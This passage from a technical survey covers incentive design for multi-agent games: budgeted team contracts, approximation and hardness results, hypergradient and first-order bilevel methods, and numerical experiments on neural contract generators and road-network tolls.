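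### Welfare, profit and success probability

Call an agent light if a payment of 1/2 is enough to make them work alone, and heavy otherwise. If all agents are light and rewards are submodular, the shrinking method also shows that the highest achievable profit, welfare and success probability are within a factor of six of one another. The leader can take the team with the highest success probability within the budget and shrink it with M = 3. The smaller team keeps at least half the original success probability, and the leader promises it at most 2/3 of the reward, so profit is at least one sixth of the original success probability. Welfare always lies between profit and success probability, so the bound covers it too.

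An affordable team contains at most one heavy agent, so an algorithm can handle heavy agents by also checking each agent alone. When only the success probability matters, doubling all the costs has the same effect as halving the budget, so a problem with one budget can be rescaled into a problem with another. Feldman and colleagues use these steps to convert an algorithm for profit without a budget into one for welfare under any budget, losing only a constant factor.

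This equivalence applies only to the algorithms, and the teams they choose can still depend on the leader's objective. An agent who gives a success probability of 0.9 at a cost of 0.9 may be the best choice for a leader who only wants success, but hiring them produces no welfare and no profit.

Aharoni and colleagues show that with submodular rewards, the highest profit is at least a fifth of the highest welfare possible with a budget of 1. With XOS rewards, the proven fraction is only 1/188. If agents' efforts complement each other, profit can be an arbitrarily small fraction of welfare. Aharoni and colleagues also observe that if payments to the team total at most b, the leader keeps at least 1 − b of the reward, so welfare is at least 1 − b times the success probability. A leader with a budget of 0.3 who maximises the success probability therefore achieves at least 70% of the best possible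 welfare.

Removing the cap can make welfare harder to approximate, because the best team's welfare may then be a small difference between a large reward and large costs. Feldman and colleagues point out that, for submodular rewards, no polynomial-time algorithm limited to value queries can approximate the best team's welfare unless P = NP.

The constants have improved, though mainly for leaders without a budget. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani (2026), in *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions*, reduce the factor for profit with submodular rewards from 258 to 3.287, or from 642.7 to 6.128 with value queries alone. Multiplying 3.287 by the gap of five between profit and welfare gives a factor of about 16 for welfare with a budget of 1. For smaller budgets, the general conversion gives about 119. A leader could not use such a guarantee to judge whether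 a particular team is good. Thoma and colleagues, who generate contracts with neural networks, knew of no earlier implementable algorithm for several agents.

### The price of frugality

Feldman and colleagues define the price of frugality as the highest welfare with a budget of B divided by the highest welfare with a smaller budget b. They consider the worst case among games in which b is enough to make any one agent work, since otherwise the smaller budget might buy nothing. With n agents and XOS rewards, this price is of order min(B/b, n), and the same is true for profit and for the success probability. For welfare with submodular rewards, they find the exact value:

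> min(⌈2B/b⌉ − 1, n), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

Halving the budget can therefore reduce welfare to a third. If three identical agents each need a third of the original budget, half the budget pays for only one. In the first example, cutting the budget from 0.6 to 0.3 reduces welfare by a factor of only 1.42.

A tiny budget cut can halve welfare if the budget was just enough for two identical agents. The loss can be larger with XOS rewards. In the example with the large and small projects, cutting the budget from 0.5 to slightly less reduces the highest success probability from 1 to 0.4.

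### One extra action

Agents often choose among several tasks instead of just working or shirking. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025) prove in *One Action Too Many* that when they do, with submodular rewards and a budget below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation factor for welfare, profit or success probability. A single agent with one additional action is enough to cause this.

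In the proof, n ordinary agents can each work or shirk, and one special agent has a good action and a bad action. The project succeeds with probability at least 1/2 if the special agent takes the good action, and almost never otherwise. Paying for the good action uses nearly the whole budget, leaving just enough for tiny payments to half of the ordinary agents. At the highest payment the leader can afford, the special agent roughly breaks even on the good action and would earn slightly more from the bad one, unless one particular set of n/2 ordinary agents works. Their work makes the bad action less useful, so the special agent chooses the good one.

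The leader therefore has to find this hidden set, which is one of about 10²⁹ candidates when there are 100 ordinary agents. An algorithm gets no information about which candidate is right until it queries the success probability for the case where exactly that set works and the special agent takes the bad action. Demand queries do not help, because a few value queries can replace each one. The result holds even if P = NP.

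The proof depends on the budget being a hard cap. In this game, a leader who overspent by a tiny fraction could pay the special agent enough to choose the good action without help from the others. The theorem therefore does not rule out good algorithms for leaders who can go slightly over budget.

A constant-factor approximation is still possible with either complication alone. If agents can only work or shirk, the algorithms above achieve this for any budget. If agents have many actions but there is no budget limit, an earlier algorithm achieves a constant factor for profit, though its guarantee does not extend to welfare.

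Gross-substitutes rewards, a subclass of submodular ones, allow a constant-factor approximation even with many actions and a budget. The name comes from markets where raising the prices of some goods never reduces a buyer's demand for the others. One example is a project with several jobs, where the leader assigns workers to jobs to get the highest total result. *One Action Too Many* proves that with such rewards, if some agents do less, each remaining agent has a best response that includes everything that agent was already doing. The special agent violates this condition by switching to the bad action when members of the hidden set stop working.

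With additive rewards, a fast algorithm can still get within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Feldman, Schlesinger and Shani show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest profit when rewards are gross substitutes, even without a budget and with agents who can only work or shirk.

### When agents play a different equilibrium

The budgeted guarantees assume an optimistic leader. Feldman and colleagues show that no budgeted algorithm has a similar guarantee that holds in every equilibrium. Suppose a single agent can make success certain by exerting effort at a cost of 1/2, and the budget is also 1/2. The largest payment the leader can afford leaves the agent indifferent between working and shirking, so shirking is also an equilibrium, and it gives the leader nothing.

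An extra cent would solve this problem, as it would for any team with submodular rewards whose agents can only work or shirk. An agent's work adds at least as much to the reward when colleagues shirk as when they work, so a payment slightly above the minimum makes working strictly better whatever the others do.

XOS rewards can create a coordination problem, as in the stag hunt. In the example with the large and small projects, payments of 0.25 to agents 1 and 2 also allow an equilibrium in which only agent 3 works. Agent 1 or 2 would add 0.2 by working, which would raise that agent's expected payment by 0.05, less than the cost of 0.1. Welfare is 0.4 in this equilibrium and 0.8 in the intended one. To rule out the worse equilibrium, the leader has to promise one of the two agents slightly more than 0.5, which raises the required budget from 0.5 to just over 0.75.

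Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*, consider agents who are still learning. When there is no budget and rewards are submodular, their method modifies any contract so that the leader's profit is within a constant factor of the intended profit in every coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent would gain by committing to one fixed choice in advance, and play among agents with vanishing regret converges to the set of these equilibria. The method scales up the payments, so a leader with a budget would first need to find a cheaper team, which is impossible when a single agent already uses the whole budget. Dütting and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for XOS rewards.

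An optimistic leader must also work out which equilibrium to recommend. Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, show that this can be hard with just two agents with many actions each, even without a budget constraint. For one subclass of gross-substitutes rewards, only a modest number of contracts are worth considering, but no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best equilibrium of a given contract unless P = NP.

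When actions complement each other, the best equilibrium is easy to find. The algorithm starts with every agent taking every action and lets agents drop actions until none wants to change. But the number of contracts worth considering can grow faster than any polynomial, and Ezra and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a profit within any finite factor of the optimum.

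### Budgets from several funders, and budgets of time

The budget may come from people with private interests. In *BROCADE* (2026), Shi, Lavi and Zhang study several funders who each report how much success is worth to them, and whose payments become the budget for hiring a team. Honest reporting is optimal only if a higher report never reduces the probability of success. An ordinary approximation algorithm may choose a worse team when the budget rises, which can violate this condition, so Shi and colleagues modify the algorithm to prevent it.

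They also prove that if the funders' payments must cover the agents' pay, no deterministic scheme with honest reporting guarantees a finite approximation factor relative to what a budget equal to the largest funder's value could achieve. This holds even with two agents and additive contributions. A randomised scheme achieves a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of funders, but only against a benchmark with a smaller budget.

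A leader may also be short of something other than money. *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries* (Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a size, such as the hours they need, and caps the team's total size instead of its payments. If the agents' contributions are otherwise additive, a fast algorithm can get within any chosen percentage of the highest profit. An agent's size does not depend on who else is in the team, although the payment they need often does.

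## Gradient methods and their convergence proofs

Many leaders set something they can vary by small amounts, such as a subsidy rate or a toll, rather than making an all-or-nothing decision like choosing a team. Such a leader can start from any design, work out which small change would raise welfare fastest, make that change and repeat. Each change shifts the equilibrium, so the leader must account for that shift too.

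### The hypergradient

Suppose every follower's equilibrium action lies strictly inside its limits. Each follower's marginal cost is then zero, which gives a system of equations F(θ, x) = 0 with one equation per action. When the leader changes θ slightly, x must change so that the equations still hold:

> ∂F/∂θ + J (dx/dθ) = 0, so dx/dθ = −J⁻¹ (∂F/∂θ).

The matrix J, called the Jacobian, contains the effect of each action on each follower's marginal cost. The hypergradient adds the direct effect of θ on welfare to its effect through the equilibrium:

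> dW/dθ = ∂W/∂θ + (dx/dθ)ᵀ (∂W/∂x),

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

In the two-player network game, the leader chooses the returns θ₁ and θ₂, and the equilibrium conditions are

> x₁ − 0.5x₂ − θ₁ = 0 and x₂ − 0.5x₁ − θ₂ = 0.

The inverse of J has 4/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere, so the starting returns of 1 and 0 give actions of 4/3 and 2/3. With actions held fixed, an extra unit of return is worth the player's action, so the direct effects are (1.33, 0.67). An extra unit of effort by one player is worth half the other's action to the other player, and nothing to the player who makes it, because that player is already at a best response. So ∂W/∂x is (0.33, 0.67), and multiplying by the inverse of J gives indirect effects of (0.89, 1.11). Adding the direct and indirect effects gives the hypergradient, (2.22, 1.78).

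As a check, raising player 1's return from 1 to 1.01 increases welfare by 0.0223. Half of the total effect comes from the shift in the equilibrium. A leader who ignored this shift would think player 1's return is twice as valuable as player 2's, but the true ratio is 5 to 4.

The hypergradient is of little use in the stag hunt. It is zero at the hare equilibrium and negative at the mixed one, where a leader who followed it would withdraw the subsidy altogether. Gradient methods can improve an equilibrium, but they give the leader no reason to pay for a move to a better one.

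### Implicit and unrolled differentiation

Implicit differentiation uses the formula directly. The leader finds the equilibrium, solves the linear system Jᵀz = ∂W/∂x, and subtracts (∂F/∂θ)ᵀz from the direct effect. This works only if the equilibrium changes smoothly with θ and J is invertible. *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* points out that J can be too large to store. With 10,000 follower actions, it has 100 million entries.

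If some actions are at their limits, the leader can instead differentiate the KKT conditions, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) do in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*. The linear system then also contains the multipliers, and it has no unique solution when a multiplier and its slack are both zero, as happens when a limit is just starting to bind.

The alternative is to simulate the followers' adjustment and differentiate through every step, which programmers call unrolling. In the network game, suppose both players repeatedly switch to their best responses. Starting from the equilibrium actions, the estimated gradient depends on how many steps the leader unrolls:

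| Steps | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.67, 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.00, 1.50 |
| 3 | 2.08, 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.17, 1.71 |
| Exact | 2.22, 1.78 |

Each step halves the error because β is 0.5. With β = 0.9, a step would remove only a tenth of it. Unrolling avoids the matrix inverse but requires storing every step, and slow adjustment can make the record too long to process. Stopping early saves memory but biases the gradient.

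*Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation* also proposes two single-level problems that bracket the leader's best result, which avoids differentiating the equilibrium. In both, the leader considers only T steps of adjustment. For the lower bound, leader and followers choose simultaneously, as in Cournot's model. For the upper bound, the leader also chooses the followers' starting actions, as a monopolist would. One example is the duopoly from the beginning of the subject, where Stackelberg's leader earns 18, with the rival moving halfway to its best response at each step.

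| T | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 17.28 | 27 |
| 2 | 17.78 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 17.996 | 18.56 |

If the followers are strongly monotone, a suitable T makes the gap as small as the leader likes. The upper bound holds only if the leader solves its problem globally, which may be difficult.

### Updating incentives while the followers adjust

Both ways of computing the gradient normally require a new equilibrium before every change of θ. Liu and colleagues instead let the leader and the followers each take one step per round. In the simplest case, the updates are

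> followers: xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ηₖ v(θₖ, xₖ)
> leader: θₖ₊₁ = the allowed design closest to θₖ + ρₖ h(θₖ, xₖ₊₁).

Here v lists the followers' marginal payoffs, and h is the hypergradient formula evaluated at their current actions instead of their equilibrium actions. The early values of h are wrong because the followers have not yet reached equilibrium. But if the process converges, the actions are an equilibrium and h is the true hypergradient.

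Convergence depends on the step sizes. The followers' steps ηₖ shrink like k^(−2/3) and the leader's steps ρₖ like 1/k, so the followers adjust ever faster relative to the leader, which makes this a two-timescale method. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the optimal design shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/3), so halving the distance takes about eight times as many rounds. If the followers choose probabilities over a finite list of actions, the proven rate is only k^(−2/7), and halving the distance takes 128 times as many rounds. In that case, the algorithm also mixes a little uniform randomness into each strategy, because early probabilities close to zero can stop it from converging.

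The theorem assumes that every design has a single, strongly stable equilibrium, towards which the followers' marginal payoffs always point. J must be safely invertible, and any noise in the followers' feedback must average to zero. The most demanding assumption is that the leader's objective, with the equilibrium substituted in, is strongly concave in θ (strongly convex for a leader who minimises). Welfare in the network game violates this assumption, but welfare minus 3 times the quadratic cost, as in the exact solution, satisfies it.

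Without concavity, the method may still find a local optimum. If there are several isolated equilibria, it follows whichever one the players' adjustment reaches. For a continuum of equilibria, Liu and colleagues suggest assuming that players make small mistakes, which leaves a single equilibrium. The leader must also know the followers' payoffs well enough to compute J.

### First-order and penalty methods

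The leader can estimate the indirect effect using only first derivatives, without any matrix, by simulating a slightly different game. In the simulation, the leader adds a small share δ of its own objective to every follower's payoff, finds the new equilibrium, and divides the change in actions by δ. In the network game with δ = 0.01, the actions rise from (1.3333, 0.6667) to (1.3422, 0.6778). Dividing the changes by 0.01 gives (0.89, 1.11), which is the indirect effect found above.

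*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) uses a related method, in which a large penalty keeps the simulated followers near their best responses. According to *First-Order Bilevel Optimization for Non-truthful Auction Design* (Ho, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the earlier method works only when followers do not affect each other's marginal costs. The 2026 paper proves that the shared-objective calculation works more generally when J is symmetric, meaning that any two followers affect each other's marginal costs equally.

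The difficulty appears when influence runs one way. Suppose player 2 responds to player 1 with β = 0.5, player 1 ignores player 2, and the leader cares only about player 2's effort. A small share in the leader's objective gives player 1 no reason to change, because player 1's own effort does not appear in it. The calculation therefore shows no benefit from raising player 1's return, even though each extra unit of return raises player 1's effort by one unit and player 2's by half a unit. The error arises because the simulated game produces J⁻¹ where the hypergradient needs its transpose.

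Ho and colleagues correct this with an auxiliary game whose Jacobian is approximately Jᵀ near the equilibrium. For strongly monotone games with N followers, the method reduces the hypergradient to about ε using a number of gradient evaluations that grows as N²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. In their application, the leader is an auctioneer who maximises revenue. Because auctions can have several equilibria, the method starts from a good approximation and takes steps small enough to stay with the same local equilibrium.

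*Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) models the followers as playing a game over many periods in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method penalises the Nikaido–Isoda gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone, which is zero only in equilibrium. A term that rewards randomising makes the equilibrium unique. The number of updates needed for a tolerance of ε grows like 1/ε and the amount of simulated play like 1/ε³, again ignoring logarithms. Because the players' payoffs sum to zero, a leader interested in welfare would need another objective, such as the effect on third parties.

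These methods guarantee only a stationary point, where the slope is close to zero. It may be the global optimum, a much worse local optimum, or neither.

### Following the gradient of social cost

A leader who can set a separate price on every action may not need the hypergradient. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), follower i pays pᵢ per unit of action, or receives a subsidy if pᵢ is negative. The leader wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x) that depends only on the actions x. The leader moves p in the direction g, the gradient of Φ at the current equilibrium, which raises the price of actions that add to social cost and lowers the price of those that reduce it.

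The proof that this works is short. In equilibrium F(x) + p = 0, where F lists the marginal costs before the prices, so dx/dp = −J⁻¹. As p moves in the direction g, social cost changes at the rate

> gᵀ (dx/dp) g = −gᵀJ⁻¹g.

Let v = J⁻¹g, so that g = Jv. The rate then equals −vᵀJv. Strong monotonicity means that vᵀJv ≥ α‖v‖² for some α > 0, so social cost falls unless v, and therefore g, is zero. If Φ is strongly convex and its minimum lies inside the limits on actions, g is zero only at the social optimum.

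The leader can ignore private costs because J appears in the proof but not in the rule. Suppose the leader wants both players in the network game to put in 2 units of effort, and Φ is half the sum of the squared shortfalls. The leader repeatedly raises each player's return by half that player's shortfall, or lowers it by half the excess.

| Round | Returns | Actions | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
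| Start | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.33, 0.67 | 1.111 |
| 1 | 1.33, 0.67 | 2.22, 1.78 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 1.22, 0.78 | 2.15, 1.85 | 0.022 |
| Limit | 1.00, 1.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 0 |

The leader ends up subsidising only player 2, without ever learning that β is 0.5.

However, the leader needs to know Φ. If social cost is the sum of the followers' private costs, the leader cannot compute its gradient without knowing those costs. The method therefore suits a publicly measurable aim, such as a pollution target, better than social welfare in the usual sense.

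Vasileiou and colleagues also prove convergence when the leader sees only followers who are still adjusting, provided the leader's steps become negligible relative to the followers' steps. The leader must know a safe region of prices in advance and skip any update that would move prices outside it. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### Caps on the parameters

A budget that depends only on θ is easy to add to a gradient method. After each step, the leader replaces a design that is too expensive with the nearest affordable one. Liu and colleagues include this replacement, called projection, in their update and require only that the affordable designs form a bounded convex set.

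The quadratic budget of 2.003 in the network game is a cap of this kind. If the leader starts with no changes and at each step adds the full hypergradient and projects the result back onto the budget set, the changes are (1.10, 0.88), then (1.05, 0.94), then (1.04, 0.96). The third pair is the optimum to two decimals.

But if the leader starts by lowering both returns by 1, the same algorithm converges to changes of about (−0.85, −1.13), with negative actions and a welfare of 1.15 instead of 9.13. This is a local optimum. The followers' game is strongly monotone and has a single equilibrium for every design, but strong monotonicity does not make the leader's objective concave.

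Even with projection, the social-gradient rule can miss the best affordable plan. In the example with a target of 2 units each, suppose the leader may raise player 2's return by at most 0.3. The rule raises player 1's return until player 1 reaches the target, and stops at actions of 2 and 1.3, with a social cost of 0.245. The best affordable plan pushes player 1 beyond the target, because player 2 responds with more effort. This plan has actions of 2.28 and 1.44 and a social cost of 0.196. A leader can find it with the hypergradient, but that requires knowing how the players respond to each other.

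### Caps on actual payments

A cap on the leader's actual spending is harder to handle because the spending depends on the equilibrium. The subsidies of 1.04 and 0.96 per unit, which cost 6.03 in equilibrium, would cost only 2.03 at the players' starting efforts. A leader who updates subsidies while the followers adjust could therefore appear to be within budget at first but end up paying about three times as much.

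The leader also cannot project onto the set of affordable designs without knowing the equilibrium at each of them. Usually, the leader instead penalizes spending with a weight λ, raising λ after overspending and lowering it after underspending. Wang and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the budget violation.

In the network game, suppose the leader may tax or subsidise each unit of effort, has a budget of 1 for net payments, and does not count payments as welfare. Since the equilibrium conditions determine the subsidies needed for any pair of actions, the leader can write both quantities in terms of actions:

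> welfare = x₁ − (x₁ − x₂)²/2
> payments = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ − x₁.

For each λ, the leader maximises welfare minus λ times payments, then adds 0.2 × (payments − 1) to λ.

| Round | λ | Net payments | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.08 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.78 |
| Limit | 0.434 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

The subsidies converge to 0.15 for player 1 and 0.50 for player 2, and the shadow price of the budget converges to 0.434. Spending in round 5 slightly exceeds the budget cap. This is harmless in a simulation, but a leader who tests each design on real followers would have overspent.

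The method finds the global optimum here because welfare is concave and payments are convex in the actions. With quadratic payoffs and actions inside their limits, payments are always convex when the followers' game is monotone, so a payment cap alone does not make the problem hard. Other payoffs or binding action limits can make payments nonconvex, and the set of affordable designs may then split into disconnected regions, as in the example from Henke and colleagues.

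Wang and colleagues allow for several equilibria, one of which the followers reach at random. Suppose one design gives the leader 30, 0 or −30 with equal probability, a second always gives 0, and a third gives 29, 29 or −1. A leader who assumes the best equilibrium chooses the first design, and one who assumes the worst chooses the second. Both designs average 0, while the third averages 19. Their theorem shows how to estimate the gradient from a single sampled equilibrium so that the estimate is correct on average, provided the leader knows how the probabilities of the equilibria change with the design. It does not guarantee that gradient steps reach the best design.

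The budget in this random version also holds only on average, so the leader may break a hard cap.

### Leaders who bear the cost of payments

The social-gradient theorem gives the prices that bring about the social optimum, regardless of their cost. In *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026) include the payments in the leader's objective, which they say earlier work on incentives in control theory generally left out. Their leader wants to keep a system near a target and pays a follower to act on the system, at a rate that depends on how far the system is from the target. The terms stay fixed for a long period, as in a Swiss programme that pays power plants and local grid operators to support the voltage.

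In the numerical example, the system loses 60% of its level each period without help, and the target is 1. If the leader pays nothing, the level settles at 0 and the squared error is 1. The best incentive under the long-horizon formula holds the level at about 0.58. The squared error is then 0.18 and the payments are 0.24 per period, for a total of 0.42. Stronger incentives could raise the level to almost 0.7, but the total would rise to about 0.44. The leader therefore stops short of the target, because the extra payments would exceed the reduction in squared error.

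The best long-run incentive in this one-dimensional case does not depend on the follower's private cost of effort, unless stability becomes a constraint. A higher cost makes the follower respond less, which reduces both the benefit of a stronger incentive and the extra payments it causes. In larger systems, the leader's cost is not convex, so the gradient formula of Matt and colleagues leads only to local optima. They also assume a single follower who considers only the current period.

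*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* models several followers who do not affect each other's payoffs, and counts every promised payment as a cost to the leader. In one example, follower 1 will switch to the leader's preferred action for a payment of 1, and follower 2 for a payment of 2. The leader gains 5 if one of them switches and 6 if both do.

| Payments promised | Leader's gain minus payments |
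|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 |
| 0 and 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 |

All four plans are stationary points. A small payment costs money and changes nobody's behaviour, so a gradient method that starts from zero stays there. The paper proves convergence to a stationary point, but in its tests the leader's objective ended at 0.07, 1.75 or 8.94 depending on the starting point.

Charging for payments still does not cap them. A leader who can tax may be able to recover the money instead. Bringing both players in the network game to 2 units of effort takes a subsidy of 1 per unit for player 2, or 2 in total. A fixed charge of 1 to each player raises the same amount without affecting anyone's effort. Both players end with a payoff of 1, up from 0.89 and 0.22, so both would accept the scheme.

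*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes all the linear payment rules that achieve this exact balance in games that unfold over time with quadratic costs. If the leader does not know the players' preferences, it can estimate them from their responses while adding small random changes to the payments and shrinking these changes as the estimates improve. Both the average loss of welfare and the average net budget then tend to zero. The total imbalance can still grow, so the leader needs a reserve, as it does when steering players who are still learning.

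### Reconciling the guarantees with the hardness proofs

The convergence theorems do not contradict the hardness proofs, because each one restricts the problem or promises less than the global optimum.

| Method | Followers | Leader's objective | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One strongly stable equilibrium | Strongly concave once the equilibrium is inserted | Global optimum |
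| Vasileiou and colleagues | Strongly monotone, with a price on every action | Social cost strongly convex in actions, payments free | Global optimum |
| Ho and colleagues | Strongly monotone | Smooth | Stationary point |
| Zheng and colleagues | Zero-sum, with a unique equilibrium | Smooth | Stationary point |
| *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* | No interaction, possibly several optimal responses | Smooth, payments charged | Stationary point |

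A unique equilibrium rules out games in which finding a good Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. In the model of Vasileiou and colleagues, the leader can also price every action without restriction, and so can bring about any combination of actions within the limits. Minimising over prices is then equivalent to minimising Φ directly, which is a convex problem. With a budget, the leader can no longer bring about all of those combinations.

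Strong monotonicity alone does not make the general problem easy. Suppose the leader again funds shares a and b of projects A and B with a budget of 3. One follower picks y₁ ≥ 0 to be as close as possible to a − 1/2, and another picks y₂ ≥ 0 to be as close as possible to b − 1/2, with the squared distance as their cost. These followers are strongly monotone, have a single equilibrium, and face fixed limits on their actions. But a − 2y₁ equals the smaller of a and 1 − a, the same expression that forced yes-or-no choices in the hardness proof. A leader who maximises

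> 2a + 10b − 11(a − 2y₁ + b − 2y₂)

within the budget therefore still faces the NP-hard knapsack problem.

This small version has three local optima: funding nothing (worth 0), funding three fifths of B (1.6) and funding A (2). A gradient method that starts from no funding stays there. The limits y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 cause this difficulty because they put kinks in the followers' responses and make the leader's objective curve upwards. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming concavity, and Vasileiou and colleagues exclude them by keeping equilibrium actions away from their limits.

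## Numerical experiments

An algorithm that is guaranteed to reach a stationary point may still find a poor design. Researchers can run it on sample games to see how good its designs are, how long it takes, and what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail. But the results hold only for games like those in the sample, which often have random payoffs. Without a bound on the optimum, researchers cannot tell whether even a large improvement is close to the best possible. All the followers in the tests below are computer models, so the tests give no evidence of how people would respond.

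### Deep Incentive Design

Most of the algorithms described so far start afresh for each game. In Deep Incentive Design, Thoma and colleagues instead train one neural network, the mechanism generator, to handle a whole class of games. The generator takes in a description of a game and outputs changes to its payoffs. A second network, trained beforehand and then frozen, predicts the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium of the changed game. The program computes the leader's objective from this prediction and passes the gradient back through the predictor to adjust the generator.

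Relabelling the players or their actions only relabels the networks' outputs. The number of weights therefore does not grow with the size of the game, and one generator can handle all square two-player games from 2×2 to 16×16 actions. Thoma and colleagues train separate generators for three tasks.

The first task is to design contracts for hidden effort. In one example, a father asks his two children to put up a Christmas tree. If both help, the tree goes up. If only one helps, it is equally likely to go up or burn down. The father sees only the result, so he can promise each child a payment for each outcome but not for helping. The leader in this task maximises profit after payments, not social welfare.

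In the second task, two players each send a job to one of up to 12 machines, and the leader uses taxes to make the last machine finish sooner. Suppose there are two machines and each job takes 1 unit of time on either. Jobs sent to the same machine run in random order, so a player who shares a machine expects to wait 1.5 instead of 1. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, the players pick machines at random, and the last machine finishes at time 1.5 on average. The leader can announce a tax of just over 0.5 on player 1 for using machine 2 while player 2 uses machine 1. Player 1 then always prefers machine 1 and player 2 chooses machine 2, so both jobs finish at time 1 and nobody pays the tax.

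In the third task, the leader starts with a target distribution over joint actions and looks for a game whose equilibrium matches it.

Each training run took about 15 hours on one graphics processor for contracts, 10 for scheduling and 6 for the target task. A trained generator produces a design for a new game in a single pass.

### Errors in the predicted equilibrium

Thoma and colleagues evaluated each design twice, first with the predictor's equilibrium and then with one that a conventional solver computed to within a small tolerance. The contract test covered 1,080 random games. The percentages in the table below show how often the leader did at least as well as with no intervention. Distance is zero when the equilibrium matches the target, and a game that made every joint action equally likely would have a distance of 0.400.

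| Task and type of equilibrium | Predictor's estimate | Exact equilibrium | Exact equilibrium after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated: change in profit | +0.25 (79%) | +0.05 (52%) | +0.29 (93%) |
| Contracts, coarse correlated: change in profit | +0.33 (83%) | +0.20 (75%) | +0.52 (97%) |
| Scheduling, correlated: change in finishing time | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) | −0.352 (75%) |
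| Scheduling, coarse correlated: change in finishing time | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) | −0.077 (97%) |
| Target, correlated: distance | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Target, coarse correlated: distance | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

When the solver computes correlated equilibria exactly, contracts lose four fifths of their predicted gain, and 48% of them leave the leader worse off than offering nothing. Scheduling loses about three quarters of its predicted gain under either type of equilibrium.

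Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may be exploiting the predictor's errors. Training favours designs with a high predicted payoff, whether the design is good or the prediction is wrong. In the stag hunt, a predictor that smoothed out the jump in welfare at a subsidy of 3 might predict a welfare of 7 at a subsidy of 2.9. A leader who pays for each unit of subsidy could then choose 2.9, where the true maximum-entropy equilibrium gives a welfare of only about 5.7.

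Another, simpler cause of the errors may be that the generator's games differ from the random games on which the predictor was trained. The predictor would then do worse on them even if nothing were selecting for its mistakes. The proposed remedy of continuing to train the predictor on the generator's games would help in both cases. A leader can also compute the exact equilibrium once before announcing a contract, and offer nothing if the contract would do harm. In these tests, that check would remove all the harmful contracts and raise the average gain above 0.05.

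The last column shows roughly how much the generator missed. Local search starting from its designs multiplies the exact gain from contracts by about six for correlated equilibria and by 2.6 for coarse correlated equilibria. Because the search explores only nearby designs, the best possible contracts may be better still.

None of the three tasks has a fixed budget. In the contract task, the leader's objective subtracts the expected payments. Thoma and colleagues phase in this deduction over the first 500,000 training steps so that the generator does not learn early on to offer nothing, a problem that gradient methods face when they start from zero payments. The scheduling task instead penalises the squares of all announced taxes, including those that nobody would pay in equilibrium. The reported finishing times also exclude any taxes the players pay.

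### Faster gradients on road networks

*Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* tests its two single-level problems on road improvements. The leader minimises total travel time plus a quadratic charge for added capacity. Because the leader minimises here, the simultaneous-choice problem gives the upper bound and the other problem gives the lower bound. On a version of the Braess network, methods that differentiate through the whole equilibrium computation reached an objective value of 28.920.

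| Steps of adjustment the leader considers | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.786 | 26.722 |
| 1 | 28.920 | 27.142 |
| 2 | Not reported | 26.789 |
| 3 | Not reported | 26.745 |
| 4 | Not reported | 28.920 |

A leader who ignores the travellers' response adds capacity to the connecting link, and the cost is 34% higher. Considering just one step of the travellers' adjustment is enough to avoid this mistake.

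The reported lower bound falls from 27.142 to 26.789 and then to 26.745 as the number of steps grows. A true lower bound cannot fall in this way, because any routes that travellers can reach in two steps can also be reached in one step from a different starting point. The first two figures must therefore be local optima. The match at four steps could also come from a local optimum, so it does not prove that 28.920 is the lowest possible cost.

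The larger test uses a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions, 76 links, 638 routes and ten links that the leader can widen. The method that considers ten steps of adjustment was almost as accurate as the exact gradient methods, and each iteration took 0.007 seconds instead of 2.5 to 5.5. It needed five to six times as many iterations but was still at least 60 times faster overall. A method that updates the design and the routes together, like the one Liu and colleagues analyse, took about 30 times as long per iteration as the ten-step method, mainly because it has to invert a large matrix.

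The followers' adjustment rule can affect running time even more than the choice of method. On the Braess network, exact differentiation took 12.5 seconds with one rule and 0.39 seconds with another, and the answers were identical.

### Starting points and known optima

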